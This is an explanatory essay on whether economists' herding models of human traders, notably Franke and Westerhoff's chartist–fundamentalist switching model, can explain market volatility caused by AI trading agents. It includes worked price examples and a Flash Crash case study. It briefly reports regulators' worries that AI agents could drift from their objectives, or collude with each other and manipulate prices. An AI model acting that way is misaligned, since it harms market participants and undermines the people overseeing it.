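# Herding, strategy switching and excess demand: can a model of human traders explain volatility caused by AI agents?

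## The claim about AI traders, and the market terms it needs

Many AI agents trading in one market could start buying and selling together, moving prices up and down by more than the news warrants. Central bankers have voiced that worry since at least 2024. Economists already explain similar swings among human traders with a family of models that goes back to around 1990. In these models, traders switch between betting that a price will return to what the asset is worth and following the recent trend, and the more popular strategy attracts more traders. Prices swing more widely when there are many trend followers. The economists Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff built one version and fitted it to real stock and currency returns.

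These models were designed to describe human traders, and whether the same mechanism would operate among AI agents is an open question. The answer matters in practice because a remedy for imitation does little about agents that act alike for some other reason.

An AI agent here is a program that works out its own trades instead of following rules its programmers wrote in advance. Rule-following programs have traded for decades and are not the main concern. An *LLM agent* uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read information and decide what to do. It might read the morning's headlines and a list of its holdings, then order the sale of 200 shares. A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns a trading policy by trial and error from rewards. It might start by quoting random prices in a simulated market, receive a reward equal to each day's profit, and after many thousands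 of simulated days settle on the quotes that earned the most.

The claim's most prominent advocate is Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change* (2026), delivered at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, that June, she warned that agents which "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" could amplify volatility in a period of stress. She thought this more likely if the agents' objectives drifted away from their original goals or from the aims of public policy. Her warning was about the future, as she said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, though that could change quickly. She also asked whether markets might need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or halt trading across a whole market.

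Some press coverage went further than the speech. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Breeden feared a meltdown caused by agents that behave identically after similar training on similar data. She used the word "meltdown" only about faulty AI models, in the passage on kill switches, and did not mention training data. The point about training data is closer to one that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that Barr was concerned about traders who rely on a small group of AI models with overlapping training data.

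Officials have also raised other risks. Barr's speech covered self-learning algorithms that collude or manipulate prices, according to Coglianese (2026), in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also pointed to a threat to liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. In a 2024 speech, *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden asked whether trading models might produce more crowded trades in normal times, with many firms holding the same position, and so make volatility worse under stress. Governor Lisa Cook said in a Federal Reserve (2025) speech that generative AI in trading "could both increase and decrease financial stability".

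### How far AI agents act in finance

All of these are warnings about a kind of market that hardly exists yet. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part, and 105 of them completed the full survey, with its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had agents in use and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year. What the agents had permission to do varied a great deal:

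| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that humans make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where a human must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Two per cent of the 105 firms is two firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments.

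The large trading houses seem to be just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, said that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. It wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. But the committee also wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

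Other figures are much higher. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of autonomy. If an agent that may act within predefined rules counts as autonomous, the UK figure rises from 2% to at least 46%.

The UK numbers have more serious limitations. The sample is small, the firms described themselves, and, more importantly, a share of firms is not a share of trading. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents handled a tenth of the orders in some market, the 2% would badly understate the agents' weight there, though nothing published about the survey suggests that this is so. The survey also found considerable dependence on the same suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms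 rated as highly material, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. The second figure is weak evidence that firms' agents would trade alike, because two firms that rent computers from the same company may still run quite different models.

Because so few AI agents trade on their own account, the evidence has to come mostly from theory and simulated markets. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was working with other authorities to test AI agents for "herding" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). One result of this work is Project Logos, a simulated market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers.

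### Returns, volatility and the people who trade

If a water company's shares rise from £100 to £102 in a day, their *return* for that day is 2%. (Researchers mostly use the logarithmic return, ln(102/100), which is 1.98%. The two are nearly the same for small moves, and logarithmic returns can be added up from day to day.) *Volatility* is the typical size of returns, usually measured by their standard deviation. A share that rises or falls 1% each day, with equal chances, has a daily volatility of 1%. If it moves 3% either way instead, its daily volatility is 3%, though its average return is still zero.

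Returns in real markets have two peculiarities. The first is *fat tails*, meaning that extreme returns occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Under a normal distribution, a share with a daily volatility of 1% would move by more than 5% on about one trading day in 1.7 million, or once in some 7,000 years. Real shares move that much many times in an investor's life. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6%, which would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

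The other is *volatility clustering*, the tendency of large price changes to follow large ones and small to follow small. If the water company falls 4% today, tomorrow's move is likely to be bigger than usual too, but it could go in either direction. Clustering is distinct from fat tails. If you shuffled twenty years of daily returns into random order, every extreme day would still be there, so the tails would be just as fat, but the clusters would be gone. A theory that explains only how extreme days arise therefore leaves clustering unexplained.

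*Fundamental value* is what an asset is worth based on its expected earnings or payouts, as distinct from its current price. Suppose investors expect the water company to pay £5 a share every year for ever, and want a 5% annual return on their money. The share is then worth 5/0.05, or £100. Traders can't observe this value directly, so they have to estimate it, and their estimates differ.

A *fundamentalist* is a trader who buys below fundamental value and sells above it. A *chartist* buys after recent price rises and sells after falls. Suppose the water company's share price rises from £104 to £110 in a week with no news about water. The fundamentalist sells because the price is above the share's fundamental value of £100, which pushes the price back towards that value. The chartist buys because the price has been rising, which pushes it further away.

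Fundamental value also gives a meaning to the phrase "more than the news warrants". Suppose the company announces that from now on it will pay only £4.75 a year, which makes the share worth £95. If every AI agent in the market sells within the same second and the price drops to £95, their simultaneous selling has done no harm, because it has only moved the price quickly to the share's new value. If the price instead drops to £85 and climbs back over the following days, £10 of the fall had nothing to do with the news, and the claim about AI traders concerns this excess.

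Trades also need someone on the other side. A *market maker* stands ready to buy and sell, and adjusts its quoted prices as orders arrive. For the water company, it might offer to buy at £99.95 and sell at £100.05, earning the ten pence difference on each share it buys and sells. Suppose orders arrive to buy 1,000 shares and to sell 700. The difference, 300 shares, is the *excess demand*. The market maker supplies the 300 from its own holdings and raises both quotes, partly to discourage more buyers. The *price impact* is how far a given excess demand moves the price. It might be a penny for a heavily traded share and much more for a thinly traded one.

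### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the explanation that economists developed for human traders comes down to a short argument:

1. Net orders move the price by a stable rule. The same excess demand produces the same change in price.
2. Traders fall into two kinds, fundamentalists and chartists, and the orders of one kind, the chartists, are noisier.
3. Traders move between the kinds, and the majority attracts.
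4. The noise within each kind does not average out in a large population.

Therefore volatility rises and falls with the mix of traders, and returns have fat tails.

"Noise" here means the part of a trader's orders that the basic strategy doesn't explain. For example, two chartists see the same rising price, but one buys twice as much because of a hunch or a different chart.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If chartists and fundamentalists were equally noisy, a change in the mix would affect the size of price moves much less. If the mix never changed, volatility would no longer cluster into high and low months. The pull of the majority in premise 3 makes changes in the mix large and lasting. Once chartists outnumber fundamentalists, more traders join them, and the market can stay noisy for some time before it drifts back. Premise 4 is needed because noise can move the price in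 a large market only if traders of one kind share it. If 10,000 traders each tossed their own coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, the purchases and sales would nearly cancel, and the imbalance would be tiny compared with the number of traders.

Whether each of these premises holds for AI agents is a question of fact, and premise 3 is the most doubtful. Economists use *herding* to mean choosing an action or strategy because others have chosen it. For example, a trader who becomes a chartist because most colleagues have done so is herding. Breeden described a *common response*, in which agents react in the same way to the same trigger because they share a model, data or a rule. These agents need no information about other agents. Barr's example of overlapping training data is also a common response, although "herd-like" is a natural description of the outcome.

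People can also produce crowded selling this way. The Bank of England's November report describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and cites market intelligence that their selling contributed to a rise in French bond yields. Such funds can all sell at once without copying each other. So it is quite possible that premise 3 is false of AI agents and the claim about them is still true.

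## How excess demand sets the price

Under the first of the four premises, net orders move the price by a stable rule. Everything else in the model, herding included, reaches the price only through this rule. In its simplest form, tomorrow's log price is today's log price plus a fixed multiple of today's average demand:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + μDₜ

Here pₜ is the natural logarithm of the price on day t, so the difference between two days is the logarithmic return. Dₜ is the excess demand per trader, and μ is the *impact factor*. If μ is 0.010 and Dₜ is +1, the price rises by about 1%. In a market half as deep, μ would be 0.020 and the same orders would raise the price by about 2%.

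Franke and Westerhoff (2011), in *Why a Simple Herding Model May Generate the Stylized Facts*, give each kind of trader a one-line demand function:

Fundamentalist: dᶠ = φ(p* − pₜ) + εᶠ

Chartist: dᶜ = χ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + εᶜ

Positive numbers are orders to buy and negative numbers are orders to sell. The symbol p* is the log of fundamental value, which Franke and Westerhoff hold constant. The coefficient φ (phi) measures how strongly fundamentalists react to a mispricing, and χ (chi) measures how strongly chartists react to the latest return. The last term in each line is noise, a random number drawn anew each day with an average of zero.

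The two groups rarely have the same number of members, so their demands need weights. The *majority index*, x, runs from −1 when every trader is a chartist to +1 when every trader is a fundamentalist. The fundamentalists' share of the market is then (1 + x)/2 and the chartists' share is (1 − x)/2, which gives the full price equation:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + μ[ (1 + xₜ)/2 · dᶠ + (1 − xₜ)/2 · dᶜ ]

The index changes from day to day as traders switch strategies, but within a single day it is just a number.

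### One day by hand

Franke and Westerhoff estimated the coefficients from daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US shares, between January 1980 and March 2007. They found φ = 0.198 and χ = 2.263, and set μ at 0.010. Suppose the water company's shares, worth £100, closed at £108 yesterday and £110 today, and that half the traders are fundamentalists, so x = 0. Leaving out the noise for now:

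1. The fundamentalists compare £110 with £100. The log difference is ln(100/110) = −0.0953, and multiplying by 0.198 gives a demand of −0.0189. They sell.
2. The chartists look at the rise from £108 to £110. The return is ln(110/108) = 0.0183, and multiplying by 2.263 gives +0.0415. They buy.
3. The average of the two is 0.0113. Multiplying by the impact factor of 0.010 gives a return of 0.011%, so the price goes from £110 to £110.01.

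The two strategies combined move the price by about a penny. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.782 for fundamentalists and 1.851 for chartists, which in an evenly split market gives a daily price move of about 1%, or £1.10. That is roughly ninety times the effect of the strategies. If the day's noise were +1.5 for the chartists and −0.5 for the fundamentalists, the price would rise by 56p to about £110.56, and 55p of that rise would come from the noise.

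The strategies matter more over longer periods, but they still work slowly. A market with only fundamentalists would close 0.2% of the gap between price and value each day, so it would take about 350 trading days to close half of it. A market with only chartists would carry over 2.3% of each day's return into the next day. The coefficients have to be small because real returns are almost uncorrelated from one day to the next. With stronger trend following, a rise would tend to be followed by another rise, while a stronger pull towards value would tend to reverse it. So in the fitted model, chartists make the market volatile mainly because their orders are erratic, and hardly at all because they chase trends.

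### Where the rule comes from

Franke and Westerhoff took the price rule from Farmer and Joshi's *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* (2002). In that paper's model, traders send *market orders*, which are requests to buy or sell at once at the best available price. A market maker fills all of them at a new price that depends on the old price and the net order.

To find the formula, Farmer and Joshi required that two orders in succession leave the price where one order of their combined size would have left it. If the new price is the old price multiplied by some increasing function of the net order, only an exponential function meets this requirement. The new price is then the old price times e^(ω/λ), where ω is the net order in shares and λ is the market's liquidity. In logarithms, the price changes by ω/λ, which is the rule above with μ in place of 1/λ. (Ross and colleagues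 later used nearly the same rule in a simulated market of LLM traders.)

For example, if an order for 300 shares raises the log price by 0.01 (about 1% in the price), a second order for 300 raises it by another 0.01, and a sale of 600 returns the price to its starting point. The price change over any period therefore depends only on the difference between total purchases and total sales. Farmer and Joshi offered this rule as a first approximation. They cited several studies of real trades in which doubling an order's size less than doubled its effect on the price.

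Many economic models instead use a market-clearing price, which adjusts until purchases equal sales, so nobody has to absorb an imbalance. *Order book model with herd behavior exhibiting long-range memory* (Kononovicius and Ruseckas, 2018) describes a herding model of this type. When its chartists want to buy, the price has to rise until the fundamentalists are willing to sell them that much. If optimism lifts the price 10% above fundamental value when the two groups are equal in size, the same optimism lifts it about 33% when there are three chartists to every fundamentalist, because there are fewer fundamentalists to sell to the optimists. The effect of an order on the price therefore depends on the mix of traders, whereas under Franke and Westerhoff's rule it is always the same.

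Most modern exchanges run an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices, rather than using a single market maker or an instantly clearing price. Suppose the book for the water company contains offers to sell 100 shares at £100.05, 100 at £100.10 and 100 at £100.30. A market order for 300 shares takes all three, and the last trade is at £100.30. If the second seller cancels first and the next offer is at £101, the same order pushes the price to £101. Impact therefore depends on which offers are standing when the order arrives, and market makers post many of them. *A Model of Market Making and Price Impact* (2021) derives impact from their quoting strategies, and concludes that impact is how market makers earn a profit while matching buyers with sellers. If that is right, impact may differ between a market where AI agents post the quotes and one where people or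 simpler programs do.

### When market makers pull back

The fixed rule assumes a market maker with unlimited credit and no fear of losses. If excess demand for the water company's shares were 300 a day for a year, this market maker would end up owing 75,000 shares and would still respond to the next order exactly as it did on the first day. A real market maker would raise its prices faster, widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, or stop quoting. Farmer and Joshi thought ignoring the market maker's risk was their most questionable assumption. Franke and Westerhoff admit in a footnote that ignoring inventory "is clearly an inconsistency", and say they accepted this to avoid blurring the model's central mechanisms.

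AI market makers could make this omission more serious. Suppose several have each learned that a jump in volatility tends to come before losses. At the next jump, they all have a reason to widen their quotes or leave, even if none is watching the others. Price impact then rises just when orders are one-sided.

Suppose the water company's shares start at £100. Demand averages −1 per trader for three days and then +1 for three days, with no news about the company. The impact factor stays at 0.010 in one market, but in another it triples to 0.030 during the sell-off and then returns to 0.010.

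| | Impact fixed at 0.010 | Impact tripled during the sell-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price after three days of selling | £97.04 | £91.39 |
| Price after three days of buying | £100.00 | £94.18 |

Purchases and sales cancel exactly in both markets, yet the second ends almost 6% lower, which can't happen under the fixed rule. The fundamentalists would eventually bring the price back, but at the estimated speed that would take years.

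Tripling the impact factor triples the volatility that a given amount of noise produces. At Franke and Westerhoff's estimates, turning every fundamentalist into a chartist would multiply volatility by 2.4. A retreat by market makers could therefore raise volatility more than the most complete herding the model allows. However, it would not make chartists' selling self-sustaining. Even with impact tripled, an all-chartist market would carry only 7% of one day's fall into the next, and impact would have to rise about 44-fold before falls sustained themselves this way.

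*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that AI market makers might leave the market together. It studies an automated market maker, a formula common in cryptocurrency trading that sets the price from the reserves of two assets in a pool. The log price changes by about twice the net order as a share of the reserves, so an order worth 1% of the reserves moves the price about 2%. Even with this formula, an order's price impact is stable only while the reserves are, and it would double if their owners withdrew half.

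Aldridge then adds market makers who earn the spread between buying and selling prices and absorb some of the orders of trend-following agents. The market makers stay until the trend followers' capital reaches a threshold, and then all leave at once. They return, and restore liquidity, only after that capital has fallen well below the threshold. These are mathematical results about stylised agents. It is unknown whether real AI market makers have such a threshold, or where it would be.

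High-frequency firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second, have created self-reinforcing waves of selling in past flash crashes. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) worried that this behaviour might spread to AI algorithms with much larger positions, though he stressed that he was describing a possible future, not the market at the time.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, is the hardest case for a fixed impact factor. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen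 minutes as the price dropped rapidly. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had regained nearly all its losses.

No constant μ can describe both that morning and 2:45 that afternoon. If impact is inversely proportional to the volume of standing orders, a contract sold at the worst moment moved the price about a hundred times as far as one sold in the morning. That estimate is probably too high, since new orders keep arriving, but even a much smaller increase would be inconsistent with a constant μ.

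The records do not clearly show that fast computerised traders left the market. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which had handled about a third of trading volume on the previous three days. The relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price did not change significantly while the price was falling, although it did for the slower market makers. The high-frequency accounts also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, as the price fell further.

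Neither group was willing to hold much. Their combined net holdings never exceeded about 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the sell order was for 75,000. So liquidity can fail even when the biggest market makers behave as usual, if they are small compared with the order. Keeping AI market makers from leaving the market would not be enough to prevent this if they had as little capacity as these accounts.

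AI agents could also make such a crash worse by adding to the selling. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how language models traded a position, then added hundreds of agents that decide the way those models did to a simulated market. A crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when 400 of the agents sold in response to falling prices.

### Liquidity that fails from within

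The Flash Crash had a huge sell order behind it, but liquidity may also fail without one. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, described a loop in which volatile prices widen the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes prices more volatile. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, looked for such feedback in the order book of a futures contract on European shares. After strong price trends over roughly a quarter of an hour, cancellations and market orders used up more of the book in the following minute, whether the price had been rising or falling. The correlation was about −0.3. Traders who post offers probably cancel them because they fear that someone else knows something they don't.

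Fosset and colleagues then built this feedback into a simulated order book. The book survived when the feedback was weak, but was certain to empty eventually if the feedback exceeded a critical strength. If many AI market makers learned to cancel their orders at the same signs of trouble, they would push a market towards that critical strength. But Fosset and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their explanation. Crises are rare, so real markets would have to stay just below the critical point or cross it only occasionally. They also point out that US shares crashed with similar severity on 28 May 1962, when the market makers were human.

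Other simulations cast doubt on how much harm withdrawal does by itself. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, simulated market makers who all pulled out of a calm market because another market was in trouble. The order book became thinner, but no crisis followed. Recovery from a shock depended on where the remaining traders placed their offers. The price came back if they kept posting them around fundamental value, but nothing pulled it back if they posted them around the current price.

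The sequel, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), added investors who had borrowed heavily and had to sell when prices fell. When offers were tied fully to fundamental value, even investors holding positions worth eight times their own capital caused no trouble. When offers were not tied to fundamental value at all, one side of the book was empty 66% of the time, even without an outside shock. Trend followers could empty the book without borrowing. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. I* (2026), they left one side empty up to 34% of the time when they acted together, but never when Novotny scrambled the direction of their trades.

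These results don't rule out AI market makers as a cause of volatility. Novotny measured how often one side of the book was empty, but each order also moves the price further when the book is merely thinner. In a Bank of England model that Novotny describes as the strongest of its kind, the withdrawal of fast traders does drive the crash. But the results suggest it is more useful to ask what price an AI market maker quotes around while it stays than whether it will leave. An agent that learns its quotes from each day's profit, like the reinforcement-learning agent described earlier, may never need to estimate what the share is worth.

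### Where a fixed factor is good enough

The fixed factor is a fair simplification for daily returns on a large share index in ordinary times. Franke and Westerhoff set out to explain daily returns, and most of these failures are over within the day. Closing prices, for example, missed most of the Flash Crash. Kononovicius and Ruseckas also found that, for certain parameter values, their herding model produced mostly identical statistics with a clearing price and with an order book. In this setting, a more realistic market maker would complicate the model for little gain.

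The defence is weaker for the claim about AI traders, which concerns periods of stress. Franke and Westerhoff's data cover 27 years, but the crash of October 1987 takes up only a few days of them, and the data end just before the financial crisis. Franke and Westerhoff also didn't test whether price impact is stable. They fixed μ at 0.010 because it only sets the units. Doubling μ and halving φ, χ and the noise leaves every price unchanged. For the same reason, no one can tell from returns alone whether a day had unusually large orders or unusually thin liquidity. In the model, volatility rises because of chartists, but similar returns could occur in a market where market makers had pulled back. To tell these causes apart in a market full of AI agents, regulators would need records of orders and quotes as well as prices.

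## How herding moves traders between two strategies

The third premise is that traders switch strategies and are drawn to the one most others use. It has to explain how chartists come to outnumber fundamentalists and why they stay in the majority long enough to have an effect. Part of the explanation comes from a puzzle about ants.

When researchers offered an ant colony two identical sources of food, most of the ants gathered at one, and later most moved to the other. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, Kirman (1993) noted that people choosing between restaurants do the same. He explained the pattern by recruitment, in which ants that find food leave a chemical trail that other ants follow.

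In the model, as Lux (2008), in *Stochastic Behavioral Asset Pricing Models and the Stylized Facts*, sets it out, an ant can change its source in two ways. It can meet a randomly chosen ant that uses the other source, and go over to that source with probability 1 − δ. It can also switch on its own, with a small probability ε. If k of the N ants use source A, the chance that this number rises by one in a given step is:

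P(k → k + 1) = (N − k)/N · [ε + (1 − δ) · k/(N − 1)]

The first factor is the chance of picking an ant that uses source B. The bracket is the chance that it then switches, either on its own or because it met an ant that uses A. The chance that k falls by one has the same form with the two sources swapped.

Suppose there are 100 ants, 90 of them at source A, with δ = 0.15 and ε = 0.002. Recruitment adds an ant to A in 7.7% of steps and removes one in 7.7% of steps. These rates are equal because an ant at B is nine times as likely as an ant at A to meet one from the other source, but there are nine times as many ants at A. Only the ants that switch on their own pull the colony back towards an even split, and they do so very weakly, so the split drifts almost at random. It drifts more slowly when it is lopsided, because fewer meetings are between ants from different sources. An ant switches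 source in about 16% of steps when the split is 90 to 10, compared with 43% when it is 50 to 50.

The colony spends most of its time lopsided if ε, the probability that an ant switches on its own, is below (1 − δ)/(N − 1), which is 0.0086 in this example. When ε is 0.02, the colony stays fairly close to an even split. When ε is 0.002, nearly every ant is at one source for long spells, and an even split is the least likely state, though each source gets half the ants on average in the long run. The colony becomes lopsided even though no ant prefers the majority and neither source is better. Kirman concluded that "herding" and "epidemics" in financial markets could come from a single random process of this kind.

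The model describes traders if the food sources are replaced with chartism and fundamentalism, as Kirman had already done for currencies in 1991. Lux describes simulations in which the exchange rate stays close to its fundamental value while fundamentalists dominate. Bubbles form when chartists take over and collapse when traders happen to drift back. Kazakevicius, Kononovicius and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the nature of the long-range memory phenomenon in socioeconomic systems* that the recruitment process is essentially the same as the voter model, in which people adopt the opinions of others they meet.

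### The switching rule

In Kirman's model, recruitment has no average direction. Franke and Westerhoff use a stronger kind of herding, in which the size of the majority changes each trader's own chance of converting. Every day, each trader converts with one of these probabilities:

Chartist becomes fundamentalist: ν · exp(s)

Fundamentalist becomes chartist: ν · exp(−s)

The *switching index*, s, measures how attractive fundamentalism is compared with chartism. When s is zero, both probabilities equal ν (nu), which Franke and Westerhoff set at 0.05. A trader would then change strategy about once every 20 trading days, or once a month, for purely personal reasons. Raising s by 0.1 makes chartists about 10% more likely to convert and fundamentalists about 10% less likely. The index has three parts:

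s = α₀ + αₓx + αₘ(p − p*)²

The *predisposition*, α₀, is a standing preference for one strategy. Its estimated value is −0.155, which favours chartism. When traders are split evenly between the two strategies and the price is at fundamental value, 5.8% of fundamentalists become chartists each day and 4.3% of chartists become fundamentalists.

The *herding* term, αₓx, represents traders' tendency to join the majority. The majority index x is negative when chartists outnumber fundamentalists, so a chartist majority lowers s and makes chartism even more attractive. The estimate of αₓ is 1.299.

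The *misalignment* term, αₘ(p − p*)², grows as the price moves away from fundamental value. It is never negative, so it can only favour fundamentalism, and because the gap is squared, overpricing and underpricing of the same size have the same effect. The estimate of αₘ is 12.65. Franke and Westerhoff justify the term with a survey of currency professionals, who increasingly expected a return to fundamental value as the exchange rate moved further from it.

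Suppose that 90% of the traders in the water company's shares are chartists, so x = −0.8, and that the price equals the fundamental value of £100. The index is −0.155 + 1.299 × (−0.8) = −1.194. A chartist switches strategy with a probability of 0.05 × exp(−1.194), or 1.5% a day, and a fundamentalist with a probability of 0.05 × exp(1.194), or 16.5% a day.

These probabilities apply to groups of very different sizes. The departing chartists are 1.5% of 90%, or 1.36% of all traders, and the departing fundamentalists are 16.5% of 10%, or 1.65%. Chartism therefore still grows, but only from 90% to 90.3% in a day. The same calculation at higher prices gives:

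| Price, with value at £100 | Chartists who convert that day | Fundamentalists who convert that day | Chartists' share the next day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £100 | 1.5% | 16.5% | 90.3% |
| £110 | 1.7% | 14.7% | 89.9% |
| £120 | 2.3% | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| £130 | 3.6% | 6.9% | 87.4% |

The flows balance when the log price is about 0.087 away from fundamental value, at a price of about £109 or £92. Above the higher price or below the lower one, the chartists' share starts to fall. Even at £130, each fundamentalist is more likely to switch than each chartist, but more chartists switch because there are so many of them.

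### Where the majority settles

The herding parameter αₓ has a critical value of 1. Without predisposition and misalignment, a small majority shrinks if αₓ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For any fixed s, the two flows balance when x equals tanh(s), an S-shaped function that is almost equal to s for small values and levels off at 1. If 55% of traders are fundamentalists, x is 0.10. When αₓ is 0.8, s is 0.08 and the flows would balance at a majority of 54%, so the majority shrinks. When αₓ is 1.299, s is 0.13 and they would balance at 56.5%, so it grows. The larger majority raises s further, and the growth stops only when so few chartists are left that departures from their group no longer exceed arrivals.

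With αₓ at 1.299, that happens at 88%. By symmetry, a small chartist majority would also grow to 88%. The market therefore has three resting points, or mixes of traders at which the flows balance. One is an even split, which is unstable because even the smallest majority starts to grow.

Predisposition breaks this symmetry. As α₀ falls below zero, the chartist majority becomes larger and the fundamentalist one harder to sustain. Below about −0.10, the fundamentalist and unstable resting points both disappear. At the estimated value of −0.155, the only remaining resting point has 92.6% chartists.

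If the price stayed at £100, the market would settle there for good. But chartists' orders are noisy, and a market with 93% chartists moves by about 1.7% on a typical day. From £100, it takes the price around 70 trading days on average to stray above £115 or below £87, which is far enough to end the chartist majority. The steps are easiest to follow by holding the price at one level after another:

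- At £100, the traders settle at 93% chartists.
- At £110, a chartist majority shrinks but survives, at about 89%.
- At about £115, it has shrunk to 74%.
- Just above £115, no chartist majority can last, and the traders go over to a fundamentalist majority of about 91%.

Traders switch back to chartism at different prices. Once fundamentalists are in the majority, herding helps keep them there until the price returns to between about £94 and £107. At £110, the market can therefore settle with either 89% chartists or 85% fundamentalists, depending on which group was in the majority before.

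The price can take a long time to return to fundamental value because even fundamentalists correct a mispricing very slowly. This is why fundamentalists held the majority for most of the 27 years of trading that Franke and Westerhoff simulated, even though the market's only resting point has a chartist majority. Chartist spells were usually short, but one lasted about 300 trading days. It ended when random orders pushed the price so far below fundamental value that traders quickly switched back to fundamentalism.

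Herding makes a majority large and persistent, but it can't make the market alternate between strategies by itself. Misalignment ends the chartist majorities, and without that term the market would go to 93% chartists and stay there. Predisposition brings the chartist majorities back. If it were much weaker, a fundamentalist majority could last forever, because mispricing only makes fundamentalism more appealing.

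The estimates do not rule out this second possibility. The 95% confidence interval for the herding parameter runs from 1.265 to 1.498, well above the critical value of 1. But if the parameter were above about 1.41 and the other estimates stayed the same, the fundamentalist resting point would reappear and the market could get stuck there. For the model to keep producing volatile spells with herding that strong, other parameters would have to change too.

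The misalignment term may be the hardest part of the rule to defend for AI agents, because an agent can respond to a mispricing only if it has some idea of what the share is worth. Agents that imitate one another without any such idea could remain chartists however far the price moved. How often agents reconsider their strategies matters less, since doing so every hour instead of every month would raise ν and bring them to the same resting point sooner.

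The rule also requires traders to respond to each strategy's popularity, but it doesn't specify how they learn about it. Franke and Westerhoff say that several explanations are possible but don't choose one. In some of Kirman's simulations, each trader received a noisy signal of what the majority thought. People can learn the majority's view from colleagues and the financial press, but an AI agent may have no comparable source.

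### Switching because a strategy has paid

A crowd of chartists can also form without herding. Suppose 100 funds trade the water company's shares, and 40 of them are chartists on Monday. By Friday, the price has slid from £100 to £96 with no news about the company, and 80 of the funds are chartists, most of them selling. Under Franke and Westerhoff's rule, funds switched because others had, and each switch made the next more likely, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

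One is that the funds followed the money. William Brock and Cars Hommes published the standard model of this in 1998, and Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, summarises it. Traders compare the recent profits of the available strategies, and the share who choose strategy h is:

n_h = exp(βU_h) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + …]

Here U_h is the past profit of strategy h, after costs, and β is the *intensity of choice*, which measures how sensitive traders are to differences in profit. Traders split evenly between the strategies when β is zero, and all choose whichever has earned the most when β is infinite.

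Suppose profits are measured in millions of pounds and β is 1.4. If fundamentalists were £0.3 million ahead before Monday, about 40% of the funds would be chartists. If chartists moved £1 million ahead during the week, their share would be 80% by Friday. No fund needs to know what any other has chosen. *Behavioural breaks in the heterogeneous agent model* makes this point explicitly about the fundamentalists in Brock and Hommes's model.

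 In that 2012 paper's description, they know all past prices and dividends, but not how many traders use each strategy.

A strategy's popularity still matters here, but only through the price. When many chartists sell, the price falls further, which makes selling on the trend more profitable and attracts more funds, so the result can look just like imitation.

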